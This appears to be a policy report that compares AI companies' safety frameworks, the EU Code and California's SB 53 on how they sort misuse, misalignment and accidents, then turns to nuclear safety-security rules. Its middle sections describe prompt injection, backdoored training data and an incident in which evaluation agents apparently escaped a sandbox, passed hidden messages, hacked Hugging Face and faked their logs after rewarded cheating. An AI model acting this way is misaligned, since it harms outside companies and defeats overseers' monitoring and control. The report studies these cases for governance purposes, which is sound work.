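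The report also describes an incident that involved neither misuse nor, as far as Anthropic can tell, misalignment. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents that monitoring didn't cover. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Better records might not have prevented the deletion, but they could have helped establish its cause. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from running without permission checks.

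### Which overlaps are duplication?

Two requirements duplicate each other only if their tests would always give the same answer. If the answers could differ, the company must show separately that its safeguard passes each test, even if it uses the same safeguard for both.

| Shared work | Needed once or twice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing hacking ability | Once, if the test includes work without human help | The ability is the same whoever starts the attack |
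| Testing weight security against outside thieves | Once | The route is the same whatever the thief plans to do |
| Testing weight security against the model | Separately | The model already runs inside the company's systems |
| Keeping logs of requests and actions | Once | The same records can serve several reviews |
| Reviewing the logs | Twice | One review looks for harmful users and another for unauthorised actions by the model |
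| Testing permissions against a hostile agent | Once for misalignment and many accidents | A blocked action stays blocked whatever the agent's reason |
| Testing refusals and testing alignment | Separately | A model can refuse criminals and still misbehave on its own |

Anthropic's plan for automated research is an example of shared records with separate reviews. The company intends to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (both people and AI systems), and training that doesn't match the published principles for its models. Keeping one set of logs takes less work than keeping two, but an employee who steals data and a model that tampers with its successor's training would leave different traces, so Anthropic would have to show that the search can find both.

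Permissions are easier to reuse across causes. Shah and colleagues argued that defences strong enough to withstand deliberate harm should also stop honest errors, and this is often true of permissions. Permissions that stop a hostile agent from deleting a live database also stop a confused one. But they don't prevent errors in actions the agent is allowed to take. The power-grid agent has permission to route electricity, so testing its permissions would not prevent it from overloading the line that nobody had recorded as overdue for repair.

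OpenAI's framework allows this kind of reuse. Its safeguards reports link each route to harm with the measures that address it, and OpenAI expects most new deployments to need few safeguards or tests beyond those already in place. The clearest duplication is in the paperwork, since describing the same classifier again in OpenAI's compliance framework doesn't make it more effective. Testing that classifier against criminals doesn't duplicate testing the model's own behaviour, because Astra could have passed either test and failed the other.

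## What happens when a person and a model are both at fault?

Separate tests for criminals and for misbehaving models make the most sense when only the person or only the model is at fault. Sometimes a person intends harm and the model also does something its developer didn't want. For example, an outsider may hijack someone else's agent, someone may train a hidden goal into a model, a company's own staff may misuse an internal model, or a thief may run stolen weights without safeguards.

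One argument against sorting risk by cause is that it misses cases where a person and a model are both at fault. A team looking for harmful users may assume the model is aligned, while a team looking for misalignment may assume nobody caused it on purpose. The counterargument is that the categories overlap, so both teams should catch a mixed case, though they would repeat some work. This holds only if at least one category requires some action at the point where the harm could start.

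### An outsider hijacks a user's agent

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Suppose a hospital clerk asks an agent to sort invoices, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of them to delete the hospital's medication records. The agent obeys. The clerk is innocent, but the attacker acted maliciously and the model followed instructions from the wrong person.

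This case meets the plain definitions of both misuse and misalignment. The attacker intends the harm and uses a model to cause it, and the model pursues an aim that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

OpenAI treats this case mainly as misalignment. The Preparedness Framework's safeguards against a misaligned model also cover "subversion by an adversary". They include training a model to rank instructions by their source, limiting its credentials and having a person approve its actions. The misuse safeguards would help less, because the clerk would pass an identity check and banning the clerk's account would punish the victim. But the framework doesn't explicitly require misalignment safeguards for a customer's agent at the High cyber level, so the hospital would depend on the kind of monitoring OpenAI chose to add for Astra.

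Google would more naturally call the attack misuse. Its definition doesn't require the threat actor to be a customer, but it does require the use of a critical capability. The agent needs no hacking skill to delete records it already has permission to delete, so a model far below Google's cyber threshold could do it. OpenAI's cyber thresholds have the same weakness, because they are based on what a model can do, while this attack relies on permissions the agent already has.

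Anthropic's misalignment threshold would cover a case in which an attacker hijacked one of the company's own research agents and used it for sabotage. It wouldn't cover the case of the hospital's agent, because the loss of one hospital's records doesn't raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

Under the EU Code, a large and sophisticated attack of this kind would count as cyber offence. It might also count as loss of control, since the clerk can no longer reliably direct the agent, although the attacker can. The provider has to assess both risks in either case. The Code also requires safeguards that hold up "under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaks as one example. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a provider would struggle to argue that hostile text in an invoice is not adversarial pressure.

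SB 53 fits this attack better than it fits a cyberattack that people closely direct. The attacker writes the instructions in advance and leaves, and the clerk doesn't know about them, so nobody meaningfully oversees what the agent does. The agent also arguably evades its user's control. The main obstacle is the amount of harm SB 53 requires, although one poisoned web page that hijacked agents at thousands of companies in an afternoon could arguably count as a single incident. A large developer that could foresee a material risk of this would have to address it in its framework, but could choose its own safeguards.

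### Someone trains a hidden aim into a model

Suppose an engineer adds training examples that teach a coding model to leave a weakness in power-grid software whenever a certain company's name appears. An outsider could try something similar by putting poisoned text where developers collect training data. The harm might come long after the person who planted the behavior has stopped being involved.

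The model is misaligned under Shah and colleagues' test because the reason for the harm lies in its training, even though it is doing exactly what the engineer wanted. A category that covered only aims that emerged by accident would not include it.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers systems that could carry out sabotage if directed toward it "either deliberately or inadvertently", so the company doesn't have to establish whether anyone meant it to happen. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into their models, on purpose or by accident, or that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold includes alignment assessments that draw on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. At the misalignment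 threshold, Anthropic promises only to report on its models and monitoring.

OpenAI's phrase about subversion is the nearest equivalent, since a person who plants an aim in a model subverts it, just as a hijacker does. OpenAI's security controls for High models add some protection earlier in the process. They include vetting outside software and requiring more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure.

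Google has no equivalent wording, but its stealth threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of where its aims came from. Google also uses security measures to prevent "unauthorized modification" of weights. At Security Level 2+, the level it recommends for its misuse thresholds, these may include checking training data for signs of tampering. However, an aim that a senior manager had approved would arguably not be unauthorised.

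Google can accept the risk at that threshold based on evidence of the model's propensities, but this evidence is especially weak when somebody has designed an aim to stay hidden. If the aim becomes active only when the model reads a particular phrase, the tests may never include that phrase. A search of the training data might find the planted examples.

The EU Code has the clearest requirement to look for tampering. A provider must reduce the risk of sabotage to training by checking its data for signs of tampering, or by another measure that achieves the same end. However, the Code exempts a model from all its security rules if a more capable model is available for public download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model, but it makes little sense for planted aims, because a better public model doesn't make a tampered one safer. The provider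 of an exempt model might still review its training data as part of the risk analysis, for which the Code lists such a review as one possible method.

SB 53 doesn't mention aims that someone plants in a model. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. A developer could argue that this doesn't cover poisoned data, because the training run that changed the weights was authorised. The harm may also be hard to classify. If the model only leaves a weakness in the grid software and a person exploits it a year later, the person has committed the cyberattack, but the model may not have.

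### Employees or executives misuse an internal model

Staff may have access to versions of a model that refuse less than the public version, or to a new model that has no customers yet. An employee could use either to plan a biological attack. The model would be at fault only for helping when it should have refused.

For its current misuse thresholds, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders, such as a dedicated insider-risk team. This level mainly stops employees from copying or altering a model's weights. For an employee who instead types harmful requests into an approved internal tool, Google relies on baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions. It says these controls deal effectively with insider misuse at the same thresholds, but the framework gives no evidence that they are enough. Stronger protection begins only at the AI research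 thresholds, where safeguards for high-risk internal deployment include measures against large-scale misuse.

OpenAI requires misuse safeguards for High models only before external deployment. It guards against misuse by its own staff through security controls, such as limiting each person's access to what their job requires. At the Critical level, OpenAI says its approach must withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company. This requirement has applied in practice since OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but the framework does not specify the necessary controls.

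OpenAI's later documents don't clearly fill the gap. Its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. But it applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight, and an employee with permission to use a model may have nothing to circumvent. OpenAI's stage-by-stage outline from November also places protection against misuse under external deployment.

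Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern people who use its products or steal its weights, so they don't clearly cover an employee with an internal tool. Its recommendations for automated research do cover such an employee. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer would have to consider internal tools with fewer restrictions than its products, and to control or monitor everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". These recommendations aren't binding even on Anthropic, and they may take effect too late, because a model can help an employee make a weapon long before AI can replace a research department.

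The EU Code's definition of "insider threats" includes senior management, other staff and AI models. It requires background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, and periodic tests of staff integrity. But these security rules deal with unauthorised access, theft and sabotage, so they may not cover an executive who is fully authorised. The Code covers that executive through its definition of "use" of a model, which includes use by the provider itself. A careful provider would therefore include its own staff in its scenarios for CBRN and cyber offence, though the provider doesn't have to complete the full assessment until the model goes on the market.

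California's weapons clause applies no matter who receives the model's help, so it covers an employee who gets expert-level advice on making a pathogen. An employee who closely directs a cyberattack probably falls outside the law's definition, as an outside hacker would. The law's provision on internal use doesn't clearly cover that employee either, because it addresses the danger of a model getting around oversight, not a person doing so.

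SB 53's whistleblower protections may be the most useful safeguard against an executive who is at fault, because the developers' frameworks give executives many of the decisions. The protections cover reports to employers as well as regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to accept the remaining risk, though the board can reverse that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy, approve each Risk Report before it goes to the board. A complaint about that officer must reach at least one board member, but the policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive.

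### When insiders want power

The most extreme version of insider misuse is an attempt to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for many soldiers and officials to cooperate, which has long been an obstacle to coups. It describes three ways the danger could grow. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people then adopt, which is a larger-scale version of the planted aim. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI abilities that help with a coup, such as planning, weapons design or hacking.

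They ask developers to add rules against helping with coups to the principles that models follow, and to audit models for secret loyalties. They also want security strong enough to keep insiders from accessing models without safeguards, and several independent parties to have access to the most powerful abilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related risk, that a company could use its internal models to gather power without anyone outside noticing. It recommends that safety frameworks cover internal deployment, with rules on who may use these models and for what.

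None of the three developers has a threshold that covers seizing power. Anthropic comes closest, because its automated-research threshold is partly about sudden changes in the global balance of power and its advice on insiders covers the chief executive. Under the EU Code, a provider must consider "concentration of power" in its broad search for risks, but can drop it if it concludes that its model poses no such systemic risk.

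SB 53 would probably miss most such coup plots. People who direct their models closely are overseeing them, and a coup without bloodshed might not cause the casualties or property damage that the law counts. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is similarly limited to deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Anthropic's definition includes the destabilisation of global systems, which a coup in a major power could cause without killing anyone.

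A company's safety framework may not restrain the people who run the company, because an executive who planned to seize power could also rewrite the framework. Proposals that involve outsiders, such as independent audits for secret loyalties, depend least on the executive's cooperation.

### A thief runs the stolen weights

A thief can run stolen weights without the developer's safeguards, which makes misuse easier and misalignment more dangerous. If the developer relied on monitors to contain a model with unwanted aims, the stolen copy would run without those monitors, and the developer could not correct it or switch it off.

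Google counts the use of stolen models as misuse, and in its section on AI research and misalignment it also warns that people could run them "without adequate control and oversight". It recommends security Level 2+ for its three misuse thresholds and Levels 3 and 4 for AI research, though both recommendations may apply to the same model file. The levels broadly follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, in which a higher level protects against more capable attackers.

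Google argues that the CBRN domain needs only the lower security level because the people a model would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. This overlooks the possibility that a skilled group could steal the weights and then sell or publish them. The high security level for AI research would solve this for any model that is also very good at AI research, but a specialised biology model might not be.

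OpenAI requires security controls at all three of its High thresholds, so it has a safeguard against theft whichever of those capabilities the thief wants. Anthropic includes theft in its recommendations for both weapons thresholds and for automated research, but not for misaligned systems. A misaligned copy on a thief's computers might fall outside the misalignment threshold, because that threshold is written for systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets.

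Under the EU Code, a provider's security measures must address non-state attackers. Samwald and colleagues describe these attackers as comparable to a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The provider must also address any other attackers it expects, so it has to judge whether to include hostile states. The Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so a provider can't assess only the version customers see.

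SB 53 covers theft by requiring the company to describe how it protects its weights, and by including the word "storage" in its definition of catastrophic risk. The evasion clause probably wouldn't apply after a theft, because the thief, not the model, would have taken the model out of the developer's control. The developer would still have to consider how a thief could use the copy for weapons or autonomous crimes.

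### Lost, or caught twice?

Overlapping categories work well for stolen weights, because security rules apply under both misuse and misalignment. They work badly for insiders, because most safeguards against misuse begin when customers get access, and most safeguards during internal deployment monitor the model. Both can therefore miss an employee who is allowed to use an internal model and misuses it, even though the documents cover both misuse and misalignment.

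| Case | Does a split by cause lose it? | Does the overlap repeat work? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Often; misuse checks look at the innocent user, and capability thresholds ignore borrowed permissions | Very little; one monitor can look for any action the user didn't authorise | Assess it with misalignment, and include hostile instructions in the tests |
| Planted aim | Not at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose wording covers it; possibly at Google and under SB 53 | Some, but a search of the training data and a test of behaviour can give different answers | Assess it under both |
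| Insider misuse | Yes, in most of the documents, until a model reaches a high threshold or the market | Hardly any | Apply misuse safeguards to high-risk internal use as well |
| Stolen weights | Rarely; a misaligned copy is the main exception | Yes, if a company tests the same defences against thieves twice | Test once, against the strictest level that applies |

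## How would a real incident be classified and reported?

Companies use risk categories to plan for possible harm. After an incident, different categories in SB 53 and the EU Code determine whether a developer must tell the authorities, and how soon. Both sets of reporting rules were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### What developers have to report

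SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The EU Code requires providers of models with systemic risk to report a "serious incident" to the AI Office.

| Rule | What happened | Must there be harm? | What must the developer know about the cause? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission | Yes, death or bodily injury | That this led to the injury | 15 days |
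| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | That a model contributed through one of the three listed kinds of conduct | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | That people lost control of it | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk | That the model used deception | 15 days |
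| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | That the model was probably involved | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | A breach is enough | That the model was probably involved | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | Yes | That the model was probably involved | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes | That the model was probably involved | 15 days |

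California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident apply only after serious harm has occurred, so the 24-hour rule mainly helps when an incident that has already hurt someone threatens to hurt more people.

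The EU deadlines start when the provider learns of its model's involvement, whatever the cause. The Code calls for a root-cause analysis, but a provider can note in its report that some information is still missing. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

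The category for cybersecurity breaches comes from the Code. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers the other outcomes in the table but doesn't mention cyberattacks. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that a hack without serious damage isn't reportable. Draft guidance on serious incidents from the European Commission (2025) leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it doesn't resolve this question.

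### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and put them in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never planned to release was mainly responsible for the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, was also involved.

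The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reports.

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED also cites a Bloomberg report that three models were involved. The third may be an internal model that, according to OpenAI, attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI does not connect that model to the Hugging Face attack.

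| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace suspicious network activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI staff find that someone has gained administrator control of an internal software service, and revoke the agents' credentials |
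| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing which model carried it out |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings on the causes, as do METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the models' behaviour independently |

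OpenAI began shutting down the test after investigating the alert. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, though it found one more version running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. The wider pause in reinforcement learning followed.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also isolating its sandboxes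 more strictly and training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

### Accident, misaligned conduct or cyberattack?

People have described the event in all three ways. The title of Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, combines two of them. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), refers to a malfunction, a cyberattack and a failure of containment.

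The incident could be classified as a **containment accident**, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to leave the sandbox and the company made ordinary mistakes. It let the test continue after the alert in June, and resumed testing two days after finding the compromise in July. It also gave the agents tasks that may have had no solution. For 198 of the 898 tasks, none of its models had ever found a solution, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

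This describes OpenAI's part well, but not the agents', because the agents deliberately broke into another company. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and considered whether to go on. Others refused to take part because they thought it was unethical. The agents who continued were not simply unaware that Hugging Face was a real company.

OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned. It found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded the cheating. Under Shah and colleagues' test, the harm therefore counts as misalignment.

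The models were trying to pass a test, and this holds even if they had no lasting goal of doing damage or gaining power. The setting also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test more than 100-fold. Many agents already had the answer but kept attacking for no gain, because they mistakenly assumed that OpenAI's scoring system would also check how they had got it.

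Hugging Face described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake*, 2026). People started the test, but nobody chose the target or approved the steps. The conduct therefore fits SB 53's clause on cyberattacks without human oversight better than the 2025 espionage campaign did, which people partly supervised. It wasn't misuse, because no person intended the harm.

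The three descriptions are compatible. OpenAI's containment failed by accident, the agents' conduct was misaligned, and the result was a cyberattack. But the documents call for different work depending on which description is used. The table's rows for Google and Anthropic assume the same incident had happened at those companies.

| Document | If it is a containment accident | If it is misaligned conduct | If it is a cyberattack without human oversight |
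|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No category | Evidence for the research category on undermining safeguards | Evidence about whether the model has Critical cyber capability |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | No category | Evidence for the stealth level, which requires an assessment of misalignment risk | Treated as misalignment, because the cyber level assumes a human attacker |
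| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No category | Evidence for the misalignment threshold and the next Risk Report | No cyber threshold |
| EU Code | A report within 5 days, if the breach is serious | The same report, and evidence about loss of control | The same report, and evidence about cyber offence |
| SB 53 | No report, because nobody was hurt | A report only if the deception category applies | No report, because the damage was far too small |

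In the EU, how the incident is described affects the risk assessment but not the duty to report. In California, whether it must be reported depends on showing that the models deceived OpenAI.

### Why California didn't require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Reports sent to the office are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI sent one voluntarily. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

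The three categories that require harm clearly didn't apply, but the deception category is harder to rule out. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether the models had deceived OpenAI, partly because the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding came out 16 days after the hearing, and the office doesn't appear to have publicly reconsidered its view.

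The law excludes deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is narrower than KQED reports, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox and, as Arnold and Llerena point out, probably hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

The deception would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. Hugging Face suffered limited damage and nobody was injured. But *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A developer could plausibly argue either that the incident met this condition or that it didn't, so the clause is a poor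 basis for a reporting deadline.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has now asked the state to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One expert told the reporter that such rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller rivals might struggle to pay for them.

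### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, according to the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). Public accounts don't make clear whether it filed a formal serious-incident report. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies informed the Commission before their incidents became public. If that is right, OpenAI informed the Commission well within five days of 20 July, when it linked its models to the attack.

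The Code could also have required an earlier report. On 5 July OpenAI knew that someone had taken administrator control of one of its internal services, and it had already traced suspicious activity there to the hacking test. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach involving its models, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could argue that a breach confined to its own research systems wasn't serious. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August, so a report might not have changed what happened.

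The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both cases. The AI Office sent requests for information after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission was still questioning the companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

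*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. The AI Office has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers could already use it and the Code counts versions with few safeguards as part of the same model. If only the research model had attacked, the Office's case might have been much weaker. Bastians and Herbosch likewise argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

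Two other OpenAI incidents show how uneven reporting has been. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about this but wouldn't say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the other incident, known as "RubyGems", when Euractiv asked the Commission about it, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a report is required.

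### Should a report depend on the outcome or the cause?

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but not whose agent it was or why it had attacked. The company went to the police, as it would have for a human attacker. If it had needed to pick a cause that day, misuse would have been the obvious but wrong choice. OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker four days later and published an explanation of their behaviour 37 days after that.

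A rule based on the outcome works better under these conditions. The Hugging Face breach was visible on the first day, but the faked logs were found only after outsiders studied the agents' records. SB 53's 15-day deadline doesn't solve this, because the period starts only when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company that investigates slowly, or never looks for deception, may have nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are meant to produce such information, so the law shouldn't require a developer to have it first.

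OpenAI had a similar problem internally. Its security staff treated the events of early July as a security incident and fixed the weaknesses they found, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly" into its safety or security categories. It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident response plan to specify which teams must respond and who can stop the work.

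Reporting by outcome also has weaknesses. SB 53 already requires a harmful outcome in three of its four categories, and its threshold is so high that the state would learn of many incidents only after people had been hurt. A very low threshold could overwhelm the AI Office or California's emergency staff with reports of minor hacks. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports on a wide range of incidents and more demanding reports on a narrower group. The brief reports would cover unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even if nobody had established loss of control or deception.

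Some dangerous conduct also has no visible outcome. If a model faked its logs but never broke into anything, the EU Code's deadlines might not apply, because there would be no breach, injury or damage. SB 53's deception category could cover that case, so it is worth keeping as an additional reason to report. A developer could send a first report within days, as the Code requires, describing what happened, and add the cause when it knows more.

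Neither California nor the EU appears to have published figures on how many incidents developers have reported. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual report by 1 January 2027, covering the incidents it has reviewed, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low number in that report wouldn't necessarily mean there had been few incidents, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026 that, according to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover.

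## Is it better to analyse the causes together or separately?

The Hugging Face break-in was an accident, misaligned conduct and a cyberattack at once. A company that assigned each cause to a different team could have produced three partial analyses of one event. The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because accidents and attacks can both release radioactive material from a reactor.

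### How nuclear safety and security came to conflict

In nuclear power, "safety" means preventing accidents and limiting the damage if they happen. "Security" means preventing, detecting and responding to malicious acts, such as theft and sabotage. Safety specialists prepare for earthquakes, broken pipes and operators' mistakes, while security specialists prepare for people who will try to get around whatever defences they find.

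The fields of nuclear safety and nuclear security have mostly worked independently, according to *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency developed its safety standards and security guidance through separate processes, and its glossaries differ in how they use some terms.

A locked door can improve security by keeping intruders away from vital equipment, but it can also harm safety by delaying an operator who has to reach that equipment in an emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, warned US plants about this in *Impact of Security Practices on Safe Operations* (1983). An NRC committee had visited five plants and found no significant effect on safety so far, but it thought one was possible.

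Some of the danger came from the NRC's own advice. Its staff had encouraged some plants to add personal entry codes and "anti-passback" features, which typically stop a card from letting its holder in again until they have left. A typing mistake or a malfunction could lock an operator out, so the NRC stopped recommending both.

Later, a large pipe burst at the Surry power station in Virginia. Water and steam soaked a security card-reader about 15 metres away, and key cards stopped opening doors, according to the NRC's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety*. The failure temporarily trapped one operator in a stairway. Staff opened the control-room doors and posted guards there instead. Surry later installed electric override switches.

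### The rule for managing conflicts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to strengthen their security, which led to more patrols and barriers and tighter limits on access. It then wrote general rules to replace the orders. While reviewing plants' new security plans and watching mock attacks, it identified further requirements, including one on conflicts between safety and security, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

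That requirement is section 73.58 of the federal nuclear regulations, the NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009). An "interface" here is any point where safety and security affect each other. Before a plant makes a planned or urgent change to its equipment, procedures, staffing or security, it must assess whether the change could harm safety or security and manage any such effect. If the plant finds a possible conflict, it must tell the staff concerned and take measures to maintain both safety and security.

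The NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015) suggests how to comply and gives examples of problems to look for. An operator's route to a fire might cross an area that guards would shoot into during an attack. A parked trailer could block the guards' view, and a new chemical tank could endanger a nearby guard post. The guide recommends that people who know each area review proposed changes, using judgement, calculations or both.

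The NRC therefore kept separate rules for safety and security, and required plants to consider the two together whenever something changes. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no known problems with its guidance, but this is the agency's opinion of its own work and doesn't show that the guidance has prevented accidents.

In March 2026 the NRC extended the requirement to plants licensed under its new rules for advanced reactors. In June, NRC (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with broader performance standards, which it expects to save industry and the agency between $561 million and about $1 billion over 30 years. If plants get more freedom to design their own security, reviewing changes will matter more, because fewer fixed rules will set the balance in advance.

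International guidance goes further towards combining safety and security. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010) recommends a single chain of management for both at each plant, joint emergency exercises and a review of every proposed change. Where safety and security unavoidably conflict, it recommends the option that minimises the overall risk to the public. The IAEA later published guidance for regulators, *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024).

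Even so, the IAEA's advisers don't recommend simply merging the two sets of basic principles. They say separate cultures were "necessary and useful" when nuclear security needed strengthening, but that it is now time for closer coordination, which could lead to a joint culture in the long term.

### How a joint analysis works

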